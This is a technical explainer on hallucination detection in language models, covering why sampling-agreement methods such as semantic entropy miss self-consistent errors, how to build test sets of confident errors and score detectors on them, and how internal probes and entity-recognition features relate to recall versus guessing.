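# Detecting language-model errors that sampling agreement misses

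## Why agreement between samples misses some errors

A large language model answers a question by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking a token, appending it to the text, and repeating until the answer is complete. This procedure does not check the answer against the facts, and models often produce fluent statements that are false. Researchers usually call such statements hallucinations and have built many automatic detectors for them. A useful detector has to work without the correct answer, because a user who already had it would not need to ask the model.

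Many detectors work by sampling several answers to the same question and checking whether they agree. The answers can differ because models normally pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. If the answers vary widely, the model was probably guessing, and the detector flags the response. This works well on guesses but misses a false answer that the model gives every time. To catch these repeated errors, researchers have turned to other evidence: the model's internal activations, its responses to a reworded question or a follow-up, search results, and the text it was trained on.

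*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. He was born in Honolulu. The error is far from random, because text about Obama often mentions Chicago, where he later worked and taught.

### Turning agreement into a score

The best-known score of this kind is semantic entropy, which measures disagreement over groups of sampled answers that share a meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published the method in *Nature*. They draw ten answers to a question, changing only the random seed. A language model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" land together; "Paris" and "Lyon" do not. The last step computes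 the entropy over the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} P(C_i \mid x)\,\log P(C_i \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $C_i$ is one group of answers, and $P(C_i \mid x)$ is the estimated probability that the model's answer falls in that group. If token probabilities are available, the estimate is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in the group, rescaled so that the groups sum to one. If they aren't, as with many commercial models, the estimate is the fraction of samples in the group. Farquhar and colleagues found that this "discrete" version performs about as well.

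Two invented sets of ten samples show the arithmetic. Cheang and colleagues use the obscure name Brenda Johnston for a subject a model has learned nothing about. The example assumes that all five cities in her row are wrong.

| Question | Ten sampled answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Brenda Johnston born? | Portland 4, Seattle 2, Denver 2, Boston 1, Tulsa 1 | 1.47 |
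| Where was Barack Obama born? (model in error) | Chicago 10 | 0 |
| Where was Barack Obama born? (model correct) | Honolulu 10 | 0 |

For Johnston, the group probabilities are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the five terms are 0.37, 0.32, 0.32, 0.23 and 0.23, which add up to a semantic entropy of 1.47. The maximum with ten samples is $\log 10$, about 2.30, when every answer is in its own group. The Chicago answer has one group with probability 1, so its semantic entropy is 0 because $\log 1 = 0$. The correct answer, Honolulu, also scores 0, so any threshold low enough to flag Chicago also flags Honolulu and every other unanimous correct answer. The residue of the agreement check is the set of false answers that score below the operator's threshold.

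Drawing more samples does little about this. If a model puts 95% of its probability on Chicago, all ten samples agree about 60% of the time. A hundred samples would include a few that disagree and give a score near 0.2, but a correct answer with 95% of the probability would get the same score. More samples give a more precise estimate of the model's probabilities, but this error comes from the probabilities themselves.

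(Anyone comparing published scores should check the estimator. According to OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), the research group's blog post on the paper, an earlier version of the method averaged the log-probabilities without weighting them. Some later papers still print that formula, and its values are not on the same scale.)

### What the method claims to catch

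Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect only what they call confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, to which a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They exclude models that are consistently wrong because they learned from erroneous data, models that "lie" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's news release (2024).

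Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for an entropy computed over exact wordings. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen false answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test counted every kind of wrong answer, including those repeated across samples, so Farquhar and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on how well the method finds arbitrary confabulations. That seems right, but the average also doesn't show how badly the method does on errors that are not arbitrary.

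Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that vary between samples from self-consistent errors, where the model's default answer and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The second range is low partly by construction, because the labels are based on the same agreement that semantic entropy measures. Some scores fall below chance because some correct answers vary a little between samples and so look more suspect than a false answer that never varies.

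The finding about model size matters more, and it does not follow from the definition. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. The share of errors that an agreement check misses therefore grew with scale. Those models date from 2024, and the experiment cannot show whether the trend continues in current systems.

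### How a false answer becomes the stable one

The plainest cause is false text. If a misconception is common in the training data, it will be the likeliest continuation.

A model can make the Chicago error even if none of its training text is false. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) argues that models are biased toward learning which words appear together rather than the relation that connects them. Its experiments covered only new facts added to already trained models, so applying the argument to original training is an extrapolation. But the argument fits the Obama case. A strong link between "Obama" and "Chicago" is enough to answer many questions about him correctly, but it gives the wrong city when the question is where he was born.

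Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, built a controlled version of this. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, a university, an employer and so on, and tied surnames to attributes with an adjustable strength $\rho$. At $\rho = 0$, a surname carries no information about the birth city, for example, and at $\rho = 0.9$ it nearly determines the city. The training text contained no false statements. As $\rho$ rose, models trained on this text gave confident wrong answers that followed the surname pattern, and detectors that had worked at $\rho = 0$ performed much worse.

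Nobody outside the developer can set or measure $\rho$ for commercial and open models, so Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia as a stand-in. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, ten times each. They then measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Agreement across the ten runs tended to be higher when this overlap was higher. This is a correlation with a proxy, though it is in the same direction as the result of the synthetic experiment.

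The popularity of wrong answers explains some confident errors but leaves many unexplained. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. Roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers named something more famous than the right answer, and 20% to 40% named something that appears with the subject more often, such as a film's producer instead of its director. When ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) was wrong about films and songs, it was more confident in answers that appear with the subject more often, with partial correlations of 0.50 and 0.66. For basketball players, the correlation was only 0.04. ChatGPT's typical wrong director was also less well known than the right one.

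None of this yet accounts for a model that can produce "Honolulu" and still answers "Chicago". Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, treat such cases as a competition between learned associations, which they call keys. Write $y_r$ and $y_w$ for the right and wrong answers, and $k_r$ and $k_w$ for the associations that lead to them. Under some simplifying assumptions,

$$\frac{P(y_r \mid x)}{P(y_w \mid x)} \;\propto\; \frac{\pi(k_r)}{\pi(k_w)} \cdot \frac{P(x \mid k_r)}{P(x \mid k_w)}$$

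The first ratio on the right compares how common the two associations were in training. The second compares how strongly the question's wording goes with each of them. On this account, a bare question about Obama's birthplace may favor Honolulu, while the same question surrounded by details of his early career shifts the second ratio toward Chicago. Tong and colleagues tested the effect of the first ratio by further training three models on facts about invented people and varying how often one fact appeared. More exposure moved preferences in the expected direction in all three models, strongly in Ministral-3 and only slightly in Llama-3.2.

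The last cause is preference tuning. After the initial training on text, developers usually tune a model on human preferences between answers, which narrows the range of answers it gives. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common falsehoods. When answers were grouped by shared words, all ten fell into one group for 40% of the questions. Grouping by embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, gave 79%, so the exact figure deserves little weight. In a comparison of two versions of Qwen3-14B, the untuned one collapsed to a single group on 1.0% of questions and the tuned one on 28.5%. The effect varies a lot by developer, with rates of 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. The collapse appeared under every grouping rule Liu tried, and neither more samples nor a higher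 temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities and so spreads the answers out, removed it. At the highest temperature tested, 38% of questions still produced a single group.

Tuning of this kind makes samples agree whether the answer is right or wrong, so an agreement check can no longer use disagreement to tell the two apart. This can happen even if the tuning creates no new false answers.

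### Three kinds of confident error

A confident error is a false answer that a model gives with high probability or repeats across samples. Three kinds appear repeatedly in the research, and they need different remedies.

An *overriding error* is a confident error on a question that the model answers correctly when asked plainly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that a model reliably got right, then asked them again in a slightly different prompt, such as one in the voice of a child who wants help with a school project. When the model then answered wrongly, its certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in 10% to 40% of cases. A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), reports a similar range of 9% to 43%. In the running example, the model makes an overriding error when it answers Chicago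 to the chatty student, after answering Honolulu to the bare question.

An *associated error* is a false answer driven by a strong learned link between the subject and the answer. Cheang and colleagues identify these errors by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name inside the model and measuring how much the output changes. About 16% of the false answers they collected from LLaMA-3-8B were associated errors by this test. These errors were more common for famous subjects, making up 14% of all answers about the most popular group and 1% of those about the least popular. They are hard for detectors to catch because the model produces them in much the same way as it recalls a true fact.

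A *held false belief* is a false answer that the model gives under every wording tried, with no sign that it stores the correct one. "Belief" is shorthand for a pattern in the outputs and implies nothing about a mind. The definition's weakness is that it depends on which wordings were tried. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that one more paraphrase can reveal that a model had the right answer, and further paraphrases can't undo that. Any count of held false beliefs is therefore an upper limit on the number of facts for which no rewording would produce the correct answer.

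These kinds overlap because different studies define them by different tests. Cheang and colleagues define associated errors by what drives the answer internally, while the other two definitions depend on what happens when the wording changes. The Chicago answer could easily be an associated error and also either an overriding error or a held false belief. No mistake should be both of the latter, but two laboratories that test different wordings can classify the same mistake differently. Simhi and colleagues count a fact as known only if the model gets it right consistently, while Kim and colleagues count it as accessible if the model succeeds in a single test condition. If a model answers "Honolulu" for only one of thirty paraphrases, its error is therefore neither an overriding error nor a held false belief.

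### Two opposite uses of "confabulation"

The original papers use the word "confabulation" in conflicting ways. Farquhar and colleagues use it for an answer that changes with the random seed. Others follow them, including *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, which describes confabulated answers as mutually inconsistent across repeated generations. Kim and colleagues give the word nearly the opposite meaning, an error that persists under every rewording and sampling setting. They take it from clinical usage, where it describes patients who fill gaps in memory with false accounts.

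The sotorasib question shows how much the two senses of "confabulation" differ. Because the model sometimes answers it correctly, Kim and colleagues would call a wrong answer a "semantic illusion", their term for an error that some rewording or resampling corrects. Yarin Gal co-authored both papers, so the difference isn't a dispute between separate research camps. Both definitions do cover a model that guesses a new wrong city for Brenda Johnston each time and never gives the right one. "Arbitrary confabulation" is a safer name for the error that changes from sample to sample.

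### Looking past the sampled answers

When a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, a detector needs a signal other than agreement, and the closest source is the computation that produced the answers. Each layer of the model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on hidden states from answers they have already marked true or false, hoping it will detect false answers to new questions. Probes need access to the model's internals, which most commercial services do not offer.

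Whatever signal a detector uses, it also flags some correct answers. These are false alarms, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that are flagged. When most answers are correct, even a low rate can make most warnings wrong. Suppose 1,000 answers have passed an agreement check, of which 950 are correct and 50 are false. A second detector that catches 30 of the 50 false answers, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, also flags 95 correct ones, so about three in four of its warnings are wrong.

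## Building a test set of confident errors and scoring a detector on it

To find out whether a detector catches what agreement misses, someone has to test it on exactly those errors. No ready-made collection will do, because a confident error belongs to one model. When Simhi and colleagues compared the overriding errors of three models in pairs, the overlap came to between 0.09 and 0.16, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The tester therefore builds a new set for each model, in six steps:

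1. Collect answers. Ask the model a few thousand questions with known answers, and record its default answer to each along with ten or more samples.
2. Grade the default answers against the reference answers.
3. Choose a threshold for the agreement check, using questions kept out of the test. One reasonable choice is the score at which the check flags 10% of correct answers.
4. Isolate the residue at that threshold. Keep the correct answers that pass the check as well, because the second detector has to tell the two groups apart.
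5. Run the second detector on both groups.
6. Report the recovery rate, which is the share of the residue that the second detector flags, together with the false-alarm rate at which it does so.

Published studies differ most at step 4. Some select errors without checking whether samples agree, so two papers on confident errors may have tested quite different mistakes.

### Four ways to isolate the errors

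Simhi and colleagues use the strictest procedure. They include an error only if the model can answer the question correctly, gives a wrong answer under a natural prompt, and gives that wrong answer with high certainty.

For the knowledge check, they ask each question six times in a plain format that includes three solved examples. One answer is greedy (the model always takes the most likely token), and the other five are sampled at a temperature of 0.5. The model passes a question only if all six answers match the reference exactly. The three models passed about two thirds of the questions on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and about a third on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. On only 3% to 5% of questions were some but not all of the six answers correct. They then ask the same questions in a different prompt, and the models get 4% to 14% of the known answers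 wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the plain format, but named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate.

The last check needs a cut-off between certain and uncertain answers. Simhi and colleagues fit one to the data:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \big[\,N_{\text{false}}(t) + N_{\text{correct}}(t)\,\big]$$

$N_{\text{false}}(t)$ is the number of false answers with certainty above $t$, and $N_{\text{correct}}(t)$ is the number of correct answers with certainty below $t$. The certainty score is either the probability of the first answer token, the difference between that probability and the second most likely token's, or semantic entropy reversed so that a higher score means more certainty. $T^*$ is therefore the cut-off that gives the fewest mistakes if we trust every answer above it and reject every answer below it. A false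 answer above $T^*$ counts as a confident error.

The result depends on how many false and correct answers go into the sum. Suppose a higher cut-off would move 20% of the false answers and 5% of the correct ones to the uncertain side. With 100 of each, the change removes 20 mistakes and adds 5, so $T^*$ rises. With 100 false and 1,000 correct answers, it removes 20 and adds 50, so $T^*$ stays low and more errors count as certain. Simhi and colleagues use equal numbers, so they count fewer confident errors than they would with the natural proportions.

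They also use steering to test whether the knowledge labels are meaningful. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations to push it toward true answers, which can only help if the model already stores the fact. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known TriviaQA questions and 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. The labels clearly track something, though most errors in both groups remained uncorrected. The natural prompts contain one solved example and the plain format contains three, so some of the errors may come from the missing examples rather than the wording.

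This procedure finds only overriding errors. If a model answers "Chicago" to every version of the question about Obama's birthplace, it fails the knowledge check, so the error never enters the test set.

A filter on agreement has no such restriction. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) draws five samples per question at a temperature of 1 and keeps only the questions on which the samples mostly agree in meaning. The remaining answers are a mixture of stable correct and stable false ones, close to what an operator would have left after checking for agreement.

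However, five samples are too few. If a model puts 80% of its probability on one wrong answer, five samples all give that answer 33% of the time, ten samples 11% of the time, and the fifteen that Tan and colleagues used about 4% of the time. A five-sample filter therefore lets through many errors for which more sampling would have produced a different answer. Liew and colleagues' scores suggest that this happened, or that their filter tolerated some disagreement. Discrete semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.76. If all five samples had agreed on every question, and the detector had used those samples, the entropy would always have been zero and the AUROC exactly 0.5.

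Cheang and colleagues select errors by their cause, without sampling. They give LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 prompts such as "The name of the father of [subject] is" and take one greedy answer to each. Then they block attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, from the subject's name to the rest of the prompt. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how much this changes the model's next-token probabilities. They label a false answer an associated error if its shift is larger than the average for correct answers. This gave 1,406 associated errors, 7,381 other false answers and 3,506 correct ones.

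Using the average for correct answers as the threshold makes the label conservative. Many correct answers fall below that average, roughly half of them if the values are symmetric, so some false answers that depend on the subject as much as an ordinary correct answer does will be placed in the other group. A more serious limit here is that an associated error need not be stable across samples. In an additional test, Cheang and colleagues scored the consistency of five samples and reached an AUROC of 0.62 on associated errors, so an agreement check would already flag some of them.

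Kim and colleagues re-ask each question under many conditions. A condition combines a paraphrase, an instruction and a decoding setting such as the temperature, and none may add a hint. To test for hints, they compared the probability of the correct answer given each paraphrase with its probability given the original question, and the difference was close to zero on average. Write $c_0$ for the original prompt and $\mathcal{V}(Q)$ for the set of other conditions. When the answer under $c_0$ is wrong, the question gets one of three labels:

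- *semantic illusion*, if the model answers correctly under at least one condition in $\mathcal{V}(Q)$;
- *expressed uncertainty*, if it never answers correctly but hedges or declines at least once;
- *confabulation* in their sense, if every answer is wrong and none hedges.

The confabulation label corresponds to a held false belief, though the model may give a different wrong answer each time. To find out how many paraphrases the labels need, Kim and colleagues drew smaller sets from a pool of 30 and compared the resulting labels with those from the full pool. At about ten paraphrases, agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure is somewhat inflated because the ten paraphrases are also in the pool of 30.

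The choice of instructions affects the number of held false beliefs far more than adding another paraphrase does. With three instructions that asked only for an answer, 36% of the wrongly answered questions were classified as held false beliefs and 2% as expressed uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues added a fourth instruction that allowed the model to say it didn't know, held false beliefs fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. A count of held false beliefs means little unless the study also publishes its instructions, because a single hedged reply under any condition removes a question from that count.

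| Procedure | When a false answer qualifies | What it collects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three checks | Six correct answers in the plain format, an error under a natural prompt, certainty above $T^*$ | Overriding errors | Leaves out facts that the model never gets right |
| Agreeing samples | Five samples at temperature 1 largely agree | Confident errors of every kind | Five samples let unstable errors through |
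| Blocked attention | Hiding the subject shifts the output more than it does for the average correct answer | Associated errors | Ignores whether samples agree |
| Paraphrases | No condition produces a correct or hedged answer | Held false beliefs, along with guesses that are always wrong | Depends heavily on the instructions tried |

The agreement filter is the natural starting point for measuring a recovery rate because it reproduces the conditions under which a second detector would work. With ten or more samples instead of five, it leaves a usable set of remaining errors, which the other three procedures can then sort by kind.

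### Why recall alone is not enough

Simhi and colleagues propose a metric for this kind of test, the CM-Score, named after their term "certainty misalignment" for a confident error on a known fact:

$$\text{CM-}d = \frac{|\mathcal{M} \cap \mathcal{C}_d|}{|\mathcal{C}_d|}$$

The set $\mathcal{C}_d$ contains the confident errors according to certainty measure $d$, and $\mathcal{M}$ contains the false answers that a method prevents, for instance by flagging them so that the system declines to answer. A strict version of the score uses only the errors that all three certainty measures select, and a flexible version uses those that at least one selects.

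The CM-Score is a recall, the share of errors caught. It ignores correct answers that are wrongly flagged, so a detector that flags every answer scores a perfect 1. Simhi and colleagues also publish accuracy on correct answers, and the two scores should be read together. Even then, they may not show which of two methods is better. If one method catches 60% of the confident errors and keeps 80% of the correct answers, while another catches 50% and keeps 90%, the first might only have a looser threshold. Fixing the false-alarm rate in advance removes this problem, which is why the recovery rate is measured at a fixed false-alarm rate.

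Selecting errors by certainty also biases the test against detectors that use certainty. Every error in $\mathcal{C}_d$ has a certainty above $T^*$, so a detector that flags answers below $T^*$ on the same measure catches none of them and gets a CM-Score of exactly 0. This score follows from the definition and provides no new information about the detector. Simhi and colleagues avoid this extreme case because the certainty-based methods they test use different formulas from the three selection measures. But all of these formulas respond to much the same property of the output, so the low CM-Scores of those methods are partly a result of the selection. Comparisons among methods that use other evidence are less affected.

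A tester needs to filter correct answers and errors by the same rule, as Liew and colleagues do. If the test set combines only highly certain errors with all correct answers, including uncertain ones, the errors will look more certain on average than the correct answers. A certainty-based detector then scores below chance merely because of how the examples were selected.

### One thousand answers

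In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong. An agreement check flags 180 of the wrong answers and 70 of the 700 right ones, so it catches 60% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 10%. A second detector has an AUROC of 0.69 and a threshold set to flag 10% of the correct answers it scores.

| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 300 | 700 |
| Flagged by the agreement check | 180 | 70 |
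| Passed on to the second detector | 120 | 630 |
| Flagged by the second detector | 34 | 63 |
| Still unflagged | 86 | 567 |

The recovery rate is 34 out of 120, or 28%. Of the second detector's 97 warnings, about a third are right.

The 63 false alarms follow directly from the chosen rate, but the 34 needs a conversion from AUROC, since most papers report no recovery rate. The simplest one assumes that the detector's scores form a bell curve for correct answers and a second bell curve of the same width for false ones, $d$ standard deviations higher. In that case

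$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad R(f) = \Phi\!\left(d - \Phi^{-1}(1-f)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $R(f)$ the recovery rate. An AUROC of 0.69 gives $d = 0.70$. A false-alarm rate of 10% puts the threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the average correct answer, and $\Phi(0.70 - 1.28)$ is 0.28.

| AUROC | Recovery at 5% false alarms | At 10% | At 20% |
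|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 18% | 31% |
| 0.69 | 17% | 28% | 44% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 46% | 64% |
| 0.93 | 67% | 79% | 89% |

The 0.69 in the example comes from Cheang and colleagues, whose best probes on LLaMA-3-8B reached that value on associated errors and 0.93 on other false answers. At 0.93, the second detector would find 95 of the 120 errors with the same 63 false alarms.

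These estimates are approximate because a detector's scores need not form two equally wide bell curves. We can check them against the share of errors caught at several thresholds, which Cheang and colleagues also report. For associated errors, the formula works well in the middle of the range. At 27.5% false alarms, it predicts that the probe catches 54%, and the measured figure is 53%. At 23% false alarms, the lowest rate they report for this group, it predicts 48% and the measured figure is 43%. For other false answers, the formula's predictions are too low. It predicts 81% at a false-alarm rate of 11%, where the probe caught 88%, and 62% at a rate of 4%, where the probe caught 84%. So the estimate of 28% is probably a little too high for associated errors, and the estimate of 79% is probably too low for the rest.

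A second caution is that Cheang and colleagues measured the 0.69 on associated errors they had not filtered by agreement, so only some of those errors belong to the residue left after sampling. Using the score in the example assumes that the errors in the residue are about as hard to detect as the average associated error.

The two checks together flag 214 of the 300 wrong answers and 133 of the 700 right ones. The second detector accounts for 63 of those false alarms, so the pair should be compared with the agreement check alone at the same number of false alarms. Under the same bell-curve assumption, loosening the agreement check's threshold until it flags 133 right answers would catch about 223 errors, slightly more than the two checks together. But the assumption fails for unanimous answers, which all get the same score. If most of the 120 errors the agreement check missed are unanimous,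 loosening its threshold gains little and the second detector is worth having, but it may not be if many of them show some disagreement. Readers can judge this if a study reports how many of the missed errors are unanimous.

### How many errors the test needs

By the usual formula for proportions, a recovery rate of 28% measured on 120 errors has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 310 errors in the residue. If 12% of all answers end up there, as in the example, the tester needs about 2,600 questions.

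The threshold adds uncertainty too. Cheang and colleagues test on 200 correct and 200 false answers at a time, so the 20 highest-scoring correct answers determine the threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate. A different draw of questions could easily have produced a threshold whose true false-alarm rate was 8% or 12%. They repeat the test with five random splits and give a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.72 for the AUROC on associated errors, which converts to a recovery rate between 24% and 33%.

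### Grading mistakes collect in the residue

For this test, rejecting a correct answer is a much worse grading mistake than accepting a false one. A false answer marked correct is lost among the many correct answers. A correct answer rejected for unexpected wording enters the set of errors, and it looks like a confident error because the model tends to repeat it every time.

Suppose 20 of the 300 answers marked wrong in the example are actually correct. Correct answers pass the agreement check 90% of the time, so about 18 of the 20 remain in the residue. Mislabelled answers make up 7% of the supposed errors before the check and 15% after it. A flawless second detector would not flag those 18, so it would appear to recover only 85% of the residue.

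Simhi and colleagues checked their exact-match grading by reading 40 randomly chosen answers it had marked wrong, and found one that was essentially right. This is only partly reassuring, because one in 40 is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%. The sample was also drawn from all the errors, and grading mistakes should be most common among the confident ones.

Softer grading can also mislabel answers. Word-overlap scores such as SQuAD-F1 penalize extra words. SQuAD-F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Honolulu", the one-word answer scores 1, while "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu" scores 0.29 and fails any pass mark above that. A detector that rates longer answers as more likely to be wrong would then look better than it is. BERTScore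 compares embeddings of the two texts, so it tolerates rewording, but two different cities can have similar embeddings, so an answer that names the wrong city can still score well.

Liew and colleagues graded the same experiments with both BERTScore and SQuAD-F1, and the choice of grader sometimes changed which detector did best. On unfiltered questions, their own detector, which disturbs the input, had the best AUROC in all twelve combinations of model and dataset under BERTScore, but in only six under SQuAD-F1. The largest difference came with Llama-2-7B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where semantic entropy scored 0.48 under BERTScore and 0.75 under SQuAD-F1. Liew and colleagues attribute the difference to the rigidity of word overlap. That may be part of the reason, but the 0.48 itself looks odd, because the discrete version of semantic entropy scored 0.67 under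 the same BERTScore labels and the two versions normally have similar scores. Their results on the agreement-filtered subset use only BERTScore, so they don't show how far the ranking on confident errors depends on the grader.

The two-stage method of Cheang and colleagues is a better one to copy. Software first extracts the name or date from the answer and accepts it if it matches the reference. All other answers go to a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, along with the question and the reference. Its instructions are to ignore spelling differences and accept synonyms. Qwen can also mark the reference itself as wrong, which is useful here because a model that repeatedly gives the right answer against a faulty reference looks exactly like one that repeatedly gives a wrong one. Someone should still check a sample of the residue by hand, because many of the remaining mistakes end up there.

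### What an average over all errors conceals

When a test mixes easy and hard errors, its AUROC is the average of the AUROCs on each kind, weighted by the number of errors of that kind. In Cheang and colleagues' data, associated errors are 16% of all false answers from LLaMA-3-8B. A detector that scored 0.69 on them and 0.93 on the rest would have an overall AUROC of 0.89. If it were no better than chance on the associated errors, the overall AUROC would still be 0.86, and a reader would have little reason to suspect a problem. With the same mixture, recovery rates of 28% on associated errors and 79% on the rest give an overall rate of 71%.

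Hedged answers can raise the average further. Kim and colleagues ran seven uncertainty-based detectors, which gave the highest suspicion scores, 0.61 on average, to questions on which the model had at some point expressed uncertainty. Held false beliefs averaged 0.54 and semantic illusions 0.43. If a test set counts "I'm not sure, maybe Chicago" as an error, a detector gets credit for flagging doubt that any user could see in the answer. This kind of mixing seems common. Kim and colleagues audited 91 conference papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty.

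## Reading whether the model is recalling or guessing

A model trained on a lot of text about Barack Obama answers a question about him from stored associations. It has none for Brenda Johnston, so it guesses a city that fits the wording of the question. The model's hidden states differ between the two cases, and a probe can often tell them apart before the model writes a word. Cheang and colleagues argue that detectors that read internal states depend mostly on this difference. If they are right, such detectors flag guesses but let recalled answers through, including wrong ones like the Chicago error.

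### How a model retrieves a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They used about 1,200 prompts per model and found three steps:

1. In the early layers, the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name fills up with information related to the subject. Most of it comes from the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately.
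2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last token of the prompt, where the model will produce its answer.
3. In the middle and upper layers, attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens, draw the fitting attribute out of the subject's hidden state and carry it to the last token. Geva and colleagues saw this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions.

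The evidence for the order of these steps comes from blocking attention, a technique that Cheang and colleagues later used to label errors. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the subject's name across a few neighboring layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, but in earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject.

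They also converted the subject's hidden state into a ranking of words. For Iron Man in GPT-2, the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share was 4% when they used the average of the vectors GPT-2 first assigns to the name, so the layers add nearly all of this material.

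A word can rank highly in that list because of any link to the subject. For Obama, "Chicago" and "Honolulu" would presumably both be near the top, and the model has to use the relation to pick one. If the link to Chicago is much stronger, the model may answer "Chicago" even though every step has worked as usual. Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the models completed correctly, so they could not check this.

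### Features that respond to familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a sign of familiarity in the hidden state at the end of a name. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Researchers often call these directions features. The study asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. It counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the cases in between. Each feature $j$ then received a score:

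$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

Here $f_j$ is the fraction of prompts of each type on which the feature is active. A score of 1 means the feature is active on every unknown entity and no known one. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the scores peaked around layer 9, and the best features worked for all four types of entity. The top "unknown" feature is active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men", while its counterpart for known entities is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

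These features can change what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" feature to the hidden state, the chat version of the small model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" feature made it invent details about a player who doesn't exist. The "unknown" feature also reduced later layers' attention to the name, which interferes with the third step of recall. But the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state itself, so these results are stronger evidence of what the features can do than of how much they matter in normal use.

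Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related circuit in the company's model, Claude. A group of features that lead the model to say it lacks the information is active by default for any question, and features for known entities suppress it. Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude said quite consistently that he plays chess.

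This can also happen without any intervention. If Claude recognizes a name but has learned little else about the person, the recognition may still suppress the refusal, and the model then produces a plausible answer. Anthropic cautions that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

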